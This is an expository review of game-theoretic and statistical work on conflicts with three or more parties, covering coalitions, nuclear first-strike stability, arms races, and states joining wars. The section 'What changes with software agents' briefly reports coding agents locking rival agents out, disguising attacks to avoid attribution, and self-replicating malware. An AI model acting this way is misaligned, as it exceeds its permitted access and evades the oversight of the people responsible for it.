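To see how much the other factors matter, Gallop solved the model for 6,888,000 combinations of strengths, costs and preferences. War occurred in 75,051 of them, or about 1.1%. That figure depends on the values he chose, so it is not an estimate of how often real disputes end in war, but three players in the model usually had an acceptable bargain. War was generally more common when the players' preferences were further apart. At intermediate distances, moving preferences further apart sometimes made war rarer, perhaps because it gave a hesitant player enough reason to threaten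 to join.

In Gallop's model, unequal strength made war less likely. This contradicts Mearsheimer's view that large gaps between the leading states are dangerous, but it fits the version of the coalition example in which nobody can win without A. The model leaves out arms races because players can't change their strength. Players also decide whether to join a war only once, at its start.

Gallop models alliances by giving a bonus to two players that fight together. If all three players have a strength of 1 and the bonus is 0.2, each ally's chance of winning rises from 33% to 40% and the lone player's falls to 20%. A small bonus hardly changes the results. A larger one makes war rarer, because the threat of a joint response is stronger, but the wars that do happen involve more players. With a very large bonus, the game behaves like a two-player game, and war disappears.

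Alliances have the opposite effect in the coalition example, where all the danger comes from the players' ability to combine. Gallop's allies still want their own preferred policies, and a third player joins the side it agrees with more. In the coalition example, no two players agree, and each pair is equally willing to rob the third.

The coalition example and Gallop's model also differ on what makes a dispute dangerous. Three parties dividing a prize may find no division that all of them accept if any two can seize the whole. In Gallop's model, players can always divide a good peacefully. Dividing it in proportion to strength would keep the peace if two players who fought risked only their own shares, since each would expect to win back what it already had, minus its losses from fighting. His result for goods is therefore compatible with the coalition example, but the two describe different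 kinds of war.

Gallop's players also cannot pay one another. If they could, players 1 and 2 in the example that ended in war could each give player 3 something worth 0.16 in return for accepting a policy of 0.1, and all three would prefer this to fighting. This fits Ray's result that disputes over public goods can be settled when payments are possible. Gallop's explanation therefore applies best to disputes in which the losers will not accept compensation, or have nobody they trust to pay it.

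### Third parties that make war less likely

Gallop acknowledges that most earlier models with a third party found that it reduces the risk of war. Those models assume a different cause of war, the two sides' ignorance about each other. A mediator who knows more than either side can correct them, and a domestic opposition that would punish a leader for backing down can make the leader's threats more believable. These arguments are compatible with Gallop's, because his neutral rule already does everything a perfectly informed mediator could do and still fails if there is no acceptable policy to propose.

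A mediator who wants only peace is also hard to believe, because such a mediator would like each side to think the other is determined to fight, whether or not that is true. Strangers need a trustworthy source of information more than old rivals do, but they have less basis for judging whether a source is trustworthy.

An outsider can also deter fighting by punishing the winners. In the coalition example, equal shares would become stable if the punishment raised the winners' losses from a fifth of the prize to a third. This works only if the outsider isn't competing for the prize, since otherwise it becomes another party that others can attack or recruit.

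*War and diplomacy on the world stage* models a limit to this method with three parties. One state knows how willing it is to fight, its enemy does not, and a third party will make war worse for the first state unless that state appears restrained. Modest opposition discourages bluffing and so helps peace. But if the opposition would be severe, a state that is willing to fight may hide this to keep the third party's support. The enemy then has no warning, and the risk of war rises even though the state could have sent a credible signal. In the model, war is also more likely when third parties believe the state is generally restrained.

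### Wars recorded as pairs

The two-party assumption also affects the evidence about real wars. For decades, most statistical studies of conflict have used pairs of states as their unit of analysis. A typical dataset has a row for each pair in each year, showing whether the two states fought and how they compared in power, trade and system of government. The usual methods assume that the rows are independent once the analyst has controlled for these features.

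Cranmer and Desmarais (2015) point out in *A Critique of Dyadic Design* that analyzing each pair of states separately makes Germany's war with Poland and Britain's war with Germany in 1939 unrelated events, although Britain declared war because Germany invaded Poland. Counted in pairs, the two world wars amount to more than 500 separate wars, over half of the twentieth century's total.

Poast (2010), in *(Mis)Using Dyadic Data to Analyze Multilateral Events*, simulated events with several participants, analyzed them as pairs, and found that the estimates were substantially biased. He proposes treating each possible group of states as one case, but the number of groups grows quickly with their size. 100 states form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. He therefore recommends keeping all the groups that formed an alliance or fought a war and only a sample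 of the rest. Schein, Paisley and colleagues (2015), in *Poisson Tensor Factorization for Inferring Multilateral Relations from Sparse Dyadic Event Counts*, instead infer hidden groups from the pattern of pairwise events over time.

Treating pairs of states as independent can make a study's results look more certain than they are. Ten states fighting five produce up to 50 pairs. If all 50 reflect one decision, counting them as separate evidence makes the study's margin of error about seven times too small. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (Carlson, Incerti and Aronow, 2021) reanalyzed 22 studies from a leading journal with a method that allows pairs sharing a member to be related. The published standard errors, which measure uncertainty, were on average about half as large as they should have been, though 67% of the statistically significant findings remained significant. The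 method does not correct for links between pairs with no member in common, so the true problem may be worse.

A study may also credit the wrong cause. Cranmer and Desmarais simulated 500 networks of 25 states in which states tended to sanction targets that others were already sanctioning. They then added a measure of shared interests that did not influence sanctions but was higher for states with the same enemies. An analysis of pairs of states wrongly found an effect of shared interests 10 to 15 percentage points more often than a model that included the tendency to pile on did. Larger margins of error would not remove this bias. But the researchers built the dependence into their data, so the simulation does not show how many published findings are wrong.

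Scholars who defend the use of pairs don't claim that pairs are independent. *A conditional defense of the dyadic approach* (2016) argues that every unit of analysis is a simplification, and that the pair is sometimes the best one for the question. *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0* (Maoz, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) found that 84.6% of the militarized disputes between 1816 and 2010 had only one state on each side. The other 377 disputes produced between 2 and 144 pairs each.

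Maoz and colleagues also argue that much of the damage comes from carelessly converting disputes into pairs of states. The standard records list Jordan on Iraq's side in the 1991 Gulf War, so a program that pairs every state with every opponent records Jordan as initiating disputes with the whole coalition. But Jordan took no military action, and the United States, Britain and France threatened it. Maoz and colleagues checked each pair by hand to see who had acted against whom. This corrects the facts about each pair, but they acknowledge that the resulting pairs, though distinct, are not necessarily independent.

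Other states may also be the reason a dispute has only one state on each side. In Gallop's example of successful deterrence, player 1 leaves player 2 alone because player 3 would join the war. A dataset of pairs would show players 1 and 2 at peace, and an analyst might attribute this to their trade or similar governments. Gallop's dissertation offers some evidence that such connections matter in practice. He compared a pairwise model of interstate crises with one that allows for links across the network of states, and the network model was substantially better at predicting crises outside the data used to fit it.

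The rivalry research described in the first section also uses pairs, so a large war that involved several rivalries may have counted more heavily than a small one. Experiments with AI agents can have the same problem. An analyst who treated the actions in Rivera and colleagues' runs as independent pairs would miss cases where one nation attacked a target because another had already attacked it.

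## First strikes and arms races among three or more nuclear powers

For most of the Cold War, analysts could reasonably treat nuclear war as a conflict between two states, because the United States and the Soviet Union owned almost all the weapons. Some worked out when one side would gain by striking first. Others used equations by the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson to study when two rivals' arms purchases would level off. Adding a third state can change the results of both calculations.

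### The calculation for two sides

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (RAND, 1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler applied the idea of crisis stability to the superpowers' nuclear forces and called it first-strike stability. They compared what a state would lose by striking first with what it might lose if it waited and the other side struck.

Suppose, for illustration, that two states each have 500 missile launchers with two warheads apiece, and that one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a launcher. An attacker that aims one warhead at each enemy launcher destroys 400 of them. The victim can retaliate with its last 200 warheads, and the attacker still has 500 to use against cities. Suppose also that each warhead that lands on a country destroys 1% of whatever is still standing there. A state that strikes first then loses 87% of its country, while a state that waits loses 99% if the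 other side attacks and nothing if it does not. As in the first section's game, a state should strike only if it thinks an attack is likely enough, which here means a chance above 87%.

Kent and colleagues concluded that the superpowers' forces at the time showed no undue instability. They also found that cutting the number of weapons does little for stability and may even reduce it. If both states in the example halve their launchers to 250, only 100 warheads survive a first strike, and the threshold falls from 87% to 69%. If each also hides 100 of those launchers from the other, 260 warheads survive and the threshold rises to 96%. Kent and colleagues therefore recommended combining reductions with better ways of basing the missiles.

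### What a third arsenal changes

Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* argues that China's growing arsenal is creating a three-sided nuclear system with a greater risk of an arms race and stronger incentives to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. NSI (2021), a research company, concluded in a report that deterrence theory does not change with three powers of similar strength. The two positions can be reconciled because the condition for deterrence stays the same, but a third arsenal changes the expected losses.

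Suppose a third state, C, has the same 500 launchers as A and B. If A attacks B as before, A has 250 launchers left and C still has all 500. This makes A an easier target, because it could retaliate against C with only 100 warheads. C would lose 63% of its country by attacking A, compared with 87% before A's strike. If A strikes both B and C, it uses all 1,000 of its warheads and faces 400 in return, which would destroy 98% of its country. So a third arsenal gives a lone attacker more reason to hold back.

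It also makes a joint attack possible. If A and C each aim one warhead at every launcher B has, only 20 launchers survive, with 40 warheads. If B divided these equally between its attackers, it would destroy 18% of each country. If A and C each put the chance of an attack by B above 18%, both would do better by striking together than by waiting. They would also have to trust each other, since each would have spent half its missiles.

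To threaten each of two attackers with 200 warheads, B would need 1,000 launchers, as many as A and C have between them. Britain adopted a similar rule for its navy before the First World War, aiming for a fleet as large as the next two largest combined. Three states cannot all follow this rule, because if A has at least as many launchers as B and C together, and B has at least as many as A and C together, then C must have none.

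### When missile defences help

Any state in a nuclear war can be an attacker, a target or a bystander. Counting every coalition, there are two possible first strikes between two states, 12 among three and 180 among five. Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, tried to measure the incentives for all of these strikes. They combined each country's offensive weapons, the share of those weapons an enemy could destroy, its defences and the national assets at stake.

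*First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* was written when the United States and Russia were cutting their arsenals, which made the British, French and Chinese forces relatively more important. It mainly examines what would happen if the United States and Russia built missile defences. Between two powers, small or medium-sized defences usually make a first strike more likely. The paper reports the opposite for several powers, because the two large powers' incentives to strike first rise, but those of the other countries fall by enough to lower the total.

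Suppose A and B each build interceptors that protect their cities, and C is a small power with only 100 warheads. An attack would destroy 80 of them on the ground, leaving 20 to face the interceptors, so in a crisis C would feel pressure to launch early.

| Interceptors each for A and B | Chance of attack above which A or B should strike the other | C's warheads that get through if C launches first | Same, if C waits and loses 80 |
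|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 79% | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Interceptors help a large power most after it has struck first, because they then face only the enemy's surviving warheads. With 200 interceptors, A could attack B and suffer no damage in return, so even the slightest fear of attack would give A a reason to strike. 100 interceptors are enough to stop C's whole arsenal, so at that number C gains nothing by launching early, and A and B still have good reason to wait.

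Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that nationwide defences generally erode stability between the superpowers, but that a limited level of defence might stop attacks by third countries, unauthorized attacks and accidental launches without eroding it. The first phase of the planned American system seemed to them to exceed that level.

Best and Bracken's result depends on adding up incentives over many possible wars. The defences made a war between the United States and Russia more tempting, and that war would have been by far the most destructive. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcome could accept every number in their analysis and still oppose the defences. Their calculation also takes each set of forces as given, but a small power whose missiles can no longer get through has a reason to build more.

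### Cioffi-Revilla's argument

Cioffi-Revilla (2024), in *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers*, argues that no levels of armaments can support stable deterrence among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances, which makes the problem two-sided again. In his view, even two-sided deterrence is fundamentally unstable. Weapons that can survive a first strike make it safer, as do arms control treaties, norms and institutions.

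The impossible fleet rule suggests the same conclusion. Three states cannot each match the other two combined, but if A and C form a lasting alliance, B can match their combined forces. This is only an analogy to his formal argument, and it assumes that safety requires matching the other side's numbers.

Deterrence may need less than that. If each state in the example hides 200 of its launchers, carrying 400 warheads in total, A and C must each expect 200 warheads in return for a joint attack on B, however many missiles they own. All three states can protect themselves this way at once. Threatening 11 attackers with 200 warheads each would require every state to hide 2,200, which is expensive but not impossible. The claim that no level is stable is therefore more convincing for forces that an enemy can find and destroy. But hidden forces deter only states that fear retaliation, and a government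 that has never faced these rivals in a crisis may not know whether they fear it.

Cioffi-Revilla proposes reducing the instability by combining military strategies with political and diplomatic ones in a stronger international security regime. But such a regime needs the agreement of the adversaries themselves, and a deal between two of them leaves the rest free to build more weapons.

Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* gives a formal result that points the other way. In its model, an international system of two to five states can be stable even when one state's gain is always another's loss, and in one well-defined sense three is the most stable number. But the model does not include nuclear weapons, with which even a losing state can destroy the winner's cities. The disagreement is therefore partly about what stability means and what kind of war the states might fight.

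### Richardson's equations for several states

Richardson began his equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. For each state, they describe how fast its stock of arms grows or shrinks. The state arms in reaction to its rivals' weapons, slows down as its own weapons become a burden, and has a constant level of grievance that would make it arm even if nobody else did. For state i in a group of any size:

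rate of change of xᵢ = (sum over rivals j of kᵢⱼxⱼ) − aᵢxᵢ + gᵢ

Here x is a state's arms level, k its reaction rate to one rival, a its restraint rate and g its grievance. With two states, arms levels settle if the product of the restraint rates exceeds the product of the reaction rates. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive this condition and interpret a stable result as a balance of power.

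Suppose that every state reacts to each rival at a rate of 0.3 a year, with a restraint rate of 0.8 and a grievance of 1. Any two states easily pass the stability test, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 is greater than 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In a larger group, each state reacts to all its rivals at once, so stability depends on its total reaction rate, which is 0.3 times the number of rivals.

| States | Reaction to all rivals together | Minus restraint of 0.8 | Level at which each state's arms settle |
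|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +0.1 | None |

Four states race without limit, although each of their six pairs would settle if left alone. Adding a third state to a pair does not start a race, but it raises the level of arms at which each state settles from 2 to 5, and the group takes two and a half times as long to recover from a disturbance.

Alliances change the result, as Cioffi-Revilla's exception would suggest. If the four states form two blocs of two and nobody arms against an ally, each has only two rivals, so the net rate is again −0.2 and the race stops. The example assumes that a state reacts to its third rival as strongly as to its first, but Deutsch and Singer's argument about limited attention would imply otherwise. If each state instead divides a total reaction of 0.3 among its rivals, the net rate stays at −0.5 for a group of any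 size.

### Does every stable group need stable pairs?

Dresselhaus (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In *Modeling a Multipolar Arms Race*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, Davis, she claims to prove that any stable pair of states can be extended to a stable group of three, and that some stable groups of three contain a pair that would be unstable alone.

The first claim is right and does not conflict with the four-state example, because it requires only that some newcomer be safe, not that all are. If the newcomer and the old pair do not react to each other, the pair behaves as before, and weak enough reactions between them will not make it unstable. The same reasoning works for larger groups. When three states react to one another at 0.3, a fourth with the same restraint can join safely if the reactions between it and the others are 0.2 instead of 0.3.

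The proof of the second claim has a mistake. The arms levels of three states can change in three independent patterns, each with its own growth rate, and the group is stable only if all three rates are negative. Dresselhaus tests for stability by checking that the rates have a negative sum and a positive product. This works for two states but not for three, because three negative numbers have a negative product. Under her assumption that any two states react to each other equally, every group of three that passes her test has one growing pattern and is therefore unstable.

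A group that meets her assumption of equal reactions cannot be stable if it contains an unstable pair. The same is true of any group in which no state disarms because another has armed. Removing a state from such a group can only reduce the pressure on the others. Even if every pair is stable, such a group may not be.

The second claim can be true if one state's weapons allow others to reduce theirs. Suppose A and B react to each other at a rate of 1.0 with a restraint of 0.8, so they race when alone. C, a protector with the same restraint, arms at a rate of 0.5 in response to each of them, and A and B each reduce their arms at a rate of 0.5 in response to C's. All three arsenals then settle at stable levels. An analyst who looked only at A and B would predict a race that C prevents, much as Gallop's third player kept the peace by threatening to join a war.

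### How well the equations fit real races

Richardson tested his model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He treated the four countries as two blocs of equal size and found that the total's annual growth increased almost linearly with the total, as his equations predict. But he had only four data points, and he left out Britain, which was competing with Germany at sea.

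Smith (2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*) points out that the same growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry, or from two countries both reacting to a third, so a study of two rivals could mistake their separate reactions to a third state for a race between them. Most surveys find little evidence of stable Richardson equations. India and Pakistan once seemed to be an exception, but the pattern in their spending from 1962 to 1997 broke down around the time both became openly nuclear powers.

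Smith also separates arms-race stability from strategic stability, since a runaway race might end in bankruptcy instead of war. In the first-strike example, a larger pair of arsenals was safer than a smaller one, with a threshold of 87% against 69%, so a race can waste money and still make a surprise attack less attractive.

Some scholars doubt that arms races among several states exist. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1971 that they were really collections of two-sided races. Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, disagrees, citing the naval competition between Britain, the United States and Japan that a treaty ended in 1922. But even if Huntington was right about how states choose whom to arm against, a collection of two-sided relationships can be unstable, as in the four-state example.

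### Stopping a race among three

Zagare models a three-state race as a prisoner's dilemma. A state that refrains from arming loses 1 and creates a benefit of 2, which all three states share equally. If all refrain, each ends up with 1, and if all arm, each gets 0. But a state gets back only 2/3 of a unit from its own restraint, which is less than the 1 it loses, so it does better by arming whatever the others do.

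Two states that refrain from arming together each gain 1/3 even if the third keeps arming, while the third gains 4/3. If the third also stops, the total gain rises from 2 to 3, so the pair could give it 5/3 in return for stopping and keep 2/3 each, leaving all three better off. The first pair is hard to form because either member would gain by going back on the deal. With the same ratio of benefit to cost, a coalition gains by refraining only if it includes more than half the group, which means two states out of three but five out of nine.

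Zagare sees this process in the naval conferences after the First World War. In 1921 the United States and Britain agreed on a proposal to limit battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3, with the smallest share for Japan. Japan held out for 10:10:7, then accepted 5:5:3 after the other two let it keep a newer battleship and promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific. At Geneva in 1927 the United States and Britain could not agree on what counted as equality between them, and the talks failed. After settling this between themselves, they reached a deal with Japan in London in 1930.

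Agreement among the three thus depended on two of them agreeing first. Zagare concludes that the conditions for such agreements are quite restrictive. His game assumes that all three choose at once, but a second challenger may wait to see what the first does, a case Zagare (2024) models separately.

### What changes with software agents

The first-strike calculation assumes that states can count one another's forces. Anthropic's coding agents did not know at first that they had rivals. A hidden force is more likely to survive an attack, but it cannot deter anyone who does not know about it. Locking the others out, as those agents could, is a first strike that brings no damage from retaliation, like an attack by a state whose interceptors stop every surviving warhead. An agent with a backup that the others could not reach would be in a better position.

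The calculation also assumes that the victim knows who attacked, but disguises like those Anthropic's agents used could hide the attacker. If B in the original example could not tell whether A or C had attacked and struck back at one of them at random, A's expected loss from striking first would halve, and the threshold would fall from 87% to 44%.

If every reaction and every form of restraint became a hundred times faster, Richardson's model would still have the same groups settling and the same groups racing, only sooner. Stability depends on whether restraint keeps pace with reaction. In the example, if the restraint rate fell from 0.8 to below 0.3, even two states would race. Restraint in his model comes from the expense and fatigue of maintaining weapons, whereas the self-replicating malware that Anthropic reported can multiply without anyone paying for each copy. Smith describes a related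 objection by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argue that the model fails for military technologies in which each further unit of effort yields more than the last.

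## States that join a war already under way

Many wars draw in states that stayed out at the beginning. In *Endogenous Information and Inter-state War Expansion*, a doctoral dissertation on late joining, Liebel (2012) counts 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, 26 of which expanded beyond the original belligerents. On average, those 26 lasted 552 days and killed about 1.08 million soldiers, compared with 358 days and 59,000 soldiers for the rest. The two world wars account for most of the deaths, but the other 24 still killed an average of roughly 140,000 soldiers. Long wars also give other states more time to join, so the figures don't show that joining makes wars longer.

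The prospect of late entry can also cause a war. Two states in a dispute have to guess whether a third will join, when and on whose side, and their guesses may differ. In Fearon's account of bargaining, each side should accept any share of the prize above its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting. Suppose A would beat B with probability 0.7 if they fought alone and 0.3 if C joined B, and that war would cost each of them 0.1 of the prize. If both think C has a 50% chance of joining, each expects an even fight and should accept anything above 0.4. But if A puts the chance at 20% and B puts it at 80%, each expects to win with probability 0.62 and demands at least 0.52, so no division satisfies both. Even a long record of disputes between A and B might not prevent this, because they already agree about each other's strength and disagree only about whether C will join.

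### Two challengers and one defender

In *Double deterrence*, which NSI also lists as *Tri-polar Deterrence*, Zagare (2023) asks how one state can deter two others. He wrote it for a project supporting US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, and had in mind two major nuclear powers dissatisfied with the international order.

He thinks existing theory is enough if the two challengers pursue separate disputes, because a defender that can deter the harder challenger can also deter the easier one, and independent disputes rarely break out together. If each dispute has a 5% chance of erupting in a given year, both will erupt in the same year about once in 400 years. Existing theory also works if the challengers act as one, because the defender then faces a single opponent, as in the Cold War. It falls short when one challenger moves only if the other has already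 moved. The second challenger's opportunity then depends on the first's choice, and the first may be counting on the second's help.

Zagare calls the challenger that moves first the primary challenger and the one that waits the secondary challenger, whichever is stronger. The game goes as follows:

1. The primary challenger demands a change or leaves things as they are.
2. If it makes a demand, the defender gives in or resists.
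3. If the defender resists, the primary challenger backs down or fights. If it fights, the secondary challenger joins the war or stays out.
4. If the defender gives in, the secondary challenger may make a demand of its own, which the defender must again accept or resist.

If the defender resists, a determined primary challenger fights, a hesitant one backs down, and a cautious one fights only if it expects the secondary challenger to join. Zagare combines these three types with four types of defender and three of secondary challenger, which makes 36 games. When all the players know one another's preferences, each can work out the result by reasoning back from the last move.

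| Primary challenger | Defender would rather fight both challengers than give in | Defender would rather give in than fight |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | No demand | No demand |
| Cautious | No demand | Demand succeeds if the secondary challenger would join a war |
| Determined | No demand | Demand succeeds |

Nobody challenges the defender in 26 of the 36 games. Even a defender that would rather give in is safe from a hesitant challenger, because it can call the challenger's bluff. The secondary challenger's preferences determine the outcome only when the primary challenger is cautious and the defender would rather give in. Zagare therefore advises a defender to concentrate on the primary challenger, above all by making its threat to resist believable, and to make discouraging the secondary challenger its lowest priority. He writes that this conclusion surprised him but seems obvious in retrospect,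 because a secondary challenger never gets a chance to act if nobody else moves.

Zagare's conclusion depends on which defenders he included. Each would either fight both challengers or not fight even the primary one. He left out defenders that would fight one challenger but not two, although that is probably a common position. If the same game includes such a defender, a determined or cautious primary challenger succeeds whenever the secondary challenger would join and is deterred whenever the secondary challenger would stay out, so the outcome depends on the secondary challenger. Zagare acknowledges that he doesn't know whether his result would hold under a weaker assumption about the defender.

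None of the 36 games leads to war with the primary challenger, because no player misjudges another. To explain such wars, Zagare makes the players uncertain about one another. If the defender is very likely to resist, nobody challenges it. If it is very unlikely to resist, a challenger either bluffs occasionally or attacks and usually wins. War is most likely in the middle range, where determined challengers make demands and the defender may be willing to fight. This is also where a cautious challenger's guess about the secondary challenger matters most. If the challenger's power is rising, Zagare expects this danger around the time its power equals the defender's.

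He also assumes that giving in to one challenger does not make the defender look weaker to the other. This is hard to reconcile with his results, in which a defender willing to fight always resists. A secondary challenger that sees a concession should therefore infer that the defender will probably concede again, unless the defender cares more about the second dispute. So even two states that have never confronted each other may have evidence of how the other will act, since each can watch how the other treats a third state. The secondary challenger's inference also strengthens his case for stopping the primary challenger.

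### Promises to an ally

A state can also join a war to defend another that is under attack, and promising to do so may prevent the war. Deterring an attack on another state is called extended deterrence. A firm promise may embolden the ally, which then has less reason to compromise, while an unclear one may fail to deter the challenger. *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) cites Germany's "blank check" to Austria-Hungary in 1914 as a promise that was too firm, because it made Austria less interested in settling its quarrel with Serbia. The American commitment to Taiwan is deliberately vague, to deter China and restrain Taiwan at the same time.

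Zagare and Kilgour model the problem with three players. A challenger may make a demand of a protégé, which depends on a defender for help. The protégé gives in or holds firm. If it holds firm, the defender supports or abandons it. If the defender supports it, the challenger backs down or fights. If the defender abandons it, the protégé loses and decides whether to leave their partnership. The table gives example payoffs from the model.

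| Outcome | Challenger | Protégé | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demand | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Protégé gives in at once | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Challenger backs down | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| War | 1 if determined, −1 if hesitant | 4 | 1 |
| Protégé loses but stays | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Protégé loses and leaves | 8 | 1 if disloyal, −1 if loyal | 0 |

The players are unsure whether the challenger is determined and whether the protégé is disloyal. If the defender knows that the challenger will fight, supporting the protégé is worth 1. Abandoning it is worth 2 if the protégé stays and 0 if it leaves, so support is better only if the protégé is more than 50% likely to leave.

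This 50% threshold also separates the game's equilibria. There are four plausible ones, and the payoffs above determine the percentages in the table.

| Equilibrium | Chance that the protégé is disloyal | Who makes demands | How often the defender supports a protégé that holds firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Above 50% | Nobody | Always |
| Separating | 46–50% | Determined challengers only | 50% |
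| Weak crisis | Below 46% | Determined challengers always, hesitant ones sometimes | 44–50% |
| Strong crisis | Below 46%, with the challenger very likely to be determined | Every challenger | 44–50% |

If the defender could bind itself to support the protégé, it would deter even determined challengers, since they get 1 from war and 4 from making no demand. But if the protégé will probably stay anyway, the defender would rather abandon it than fight, and everyone knows this. The best the defender can do is leave the others unsure, which Zagare and Kilgour call a straddle strategy. The percentages describe how likely the others should think its support is, so the defender does not have to choose at random.

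The straddle is risky. Suppose the challenger is equally likely to be determined or hesitant, and the protégé has a 20% chance of being disloyal. The game then has a weak crisis equilibrium in which a hesitant challenger makes a demand about 9% of the time, the protégé holds firm about 92% of the time, and the defender then supports it about 46% of the time. War breaks out in about 21% of cases. If the protégé were 60% likely to be disloyal, there would be no wars, so a less reliable ally is easier to protect in this example.

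The game includes only part of the danger of a firm promise. A protégé can refuse to compromise, but it can't start the quarrel, and when the defender's promise is believable the challenger makes no demand, so the protégé's stubbornness does no harm. The evidence that promises embolden allies comes from historical cases in which an ally, such as Austria-Hungary, could make demands itself.

### Britain in 1914

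Zagare and Kilgour apply the game to July 1914, with Germany as the challenger, France as the protégé and Britain as the defender. Russia and Austria-Hungary appear only indirectly, through what France and Germany wanted. Britain had little interest in the Balkans, where the crisis began, but France's defeat would have harmed it. Its foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had written in 1906 that if France and Germany fought, "it will be very difficult for us to stay out of it", but he left open what Britain would do.

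France could not easily threaten to switch sides. Zagare and Kilgour argue that Britain's uncertainty about what would follow if it abandoned France had the same effect as uncertainty about a protégé's loyalty. On 30 July, Grey rejected a German offer not to annex any part of France or Belgium if Britain stayed neutral. On 4 August, German troops entered Belgium, and Britain issued an ultimatum and went to war. Britain's entry surprised Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg.

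The policy had seemed to work before. Germany clashed with France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 and backed down both times, which suggests it was a hesitant challenger then. By 1914 its leaders preferred a general war to backing down, and the Kaiser had boasted in early July that "this time I shall not chicken out". No straddle deters a determined challenger in this game. The three powers' shared history of confrontation may have misled them, because it came from crises in which Germany had been hesitant.

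Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, later wrote that an early and clear British declaration might have prevented the war, and several scholars have agreed. Zagare and Kilgour reply that Grey could not have made such a declaration believable. The cabinet was divided, many in the governing Liberal party opposed entering the war, and public opinion favored neutrality until the invasion of Belgium. In their view, Grey's policy was the best available, and it failed because of what Germany wanted.

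The political scientist Timothy Crawford argues instead that Grey's leverage was weak because France and Germany both had strong allies to fall back on. Zagare and Kilgour fairly object that nobody has shown that France and Germany lacked such allies when Grey succeeded earlier. But their own explanation is also hard to test. Their main evidence that Germany was determined is that it fought, and they concede that several of the game's equilibria fit the years from 1905 to 1914. They also can't rule out that German leaders preferred war to the status quo, in which case no British policy would have deterred them. The game shows why Grey might not have been able to make a clear promise, but not that such a promise would have failed.

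### Dragged in or standing aside

In 1914, most of the great powers followed their allies to war, though Britain hesitated. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Germany. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) call the first pattern chain-ganging, in which a state ties itself to a reckless ally because it could not survive the ally's defeat. They call the second buck-passing, in which a state leaves others to stop an aggressor.

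Waltz explained both errors, following an ally into war and leaving the fighting to others, as typical of a multipolar world. With two dominant powers, neither depends on its allies for survival, so neither has to follow them into war, and no other state is strong enough to fight in its place. With several powers, a state can make either error, and his theory does not predict which. Christensen and Snyder object that a theory compatible with opposite policies does not explain either one.

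Christensen and Snyder argue that leaders' beliefs about warfare influenced whether states joined a war early or waited. Before 1914, leaders thought that attackers had the advantage, so an ally might collapse within weeks if they delayed. In the 1930s, leaders thought that defenders had the advantage, so fighting seemed likely to bring heavy losses and an ally seemed able to hold out alone. On this view, the two generations drew opposite conclusions from a similar map and a similar number of powers. Christensen and Snyder consider both beliefs mistaken, and attribute the first to the influence of military organizations and the second to the experience of the previous war.

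The idea fits both cases, but it was designed to. It also applies best to states that border one another in a checkerboard pattern, as the continental powers did. Britain was an island with a small army, which may partly explain why it could wait longer than Russia or France. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies the theory to America's allies in Asia and expects them to have less room to hedge between Washington and Beijing.

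States are more tempted to pass the buck when there are more possible rescuers. Suppose that any one state could stop an aggressor, and that each state would gain 10 if someone did, less 5 if it acted itself. If each state acts with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting, the chance that nobody acts is 25% with two possible rescuers, 35% with three and 42% with five. A belief that attackers have the advantage could offset this by making inaction more dangerous, but it could also lead allies to drag one another into war.

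### Who joins, and on which side

*When and Whom to Join* (Joyce, Ghosn and Bayer, 2013) examines which states joined disputes between 1816 and 2001. Earlier studies had mostly examined whether a state joined, not which side it joined, and this can hide important differences. For example, a feature of a state might raise its chance of joining the side that started the dispute from 2% to 4% and lower its chance of joining the target from 4% to 2%. A study that ignored sides would find a 6% chance of joining with or without the feature, so the feature would appear not to matter.

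The researchers used a competing-risks model, which estimates how likely a bystander is to join the initiator, and how likely it is to join the target, at each point in a dispute. Once it joins one side, it can no longer join the other. The model also uses data on bystanders that never join, which show how long a state in their position can stay out. It makes no assumption about whether the basic risk of joining rises or falls as the dispute continues.

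The main sample limited bystanders to major powers and states that bordered a belligerent. It covered about 40% of the possible combinations of two belligerents and a bystander, and left out 54 cases of joining. Joyce and colleagues also ran the analysis with all bystanders, and ran both versions with and without the world wars, for a total of four samples.

| Feature | Risk of joining the initiator | Risk of joining the target |
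|---|---|---|
| Greater capability | Higher, but clearly so in only one sample | Higher at first, then fading |
| Being nearby | Higher at first, usually fading | Higher at first, usually fading |
| Autocratic government | Higher at first, then fading | No clear effect |
| Rivalry | Higher in all four samples | Higher in two samples |
| A major power has already joined | No clear effect | Higher at first, then fading |

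Strong states thus join more consistently on the target's side, and autocracies on the initiator's. Once one great power joins, others are more likely to help the target. This suggests that joining can spread but does not prove it, because the same event may have alarmed several states at once.

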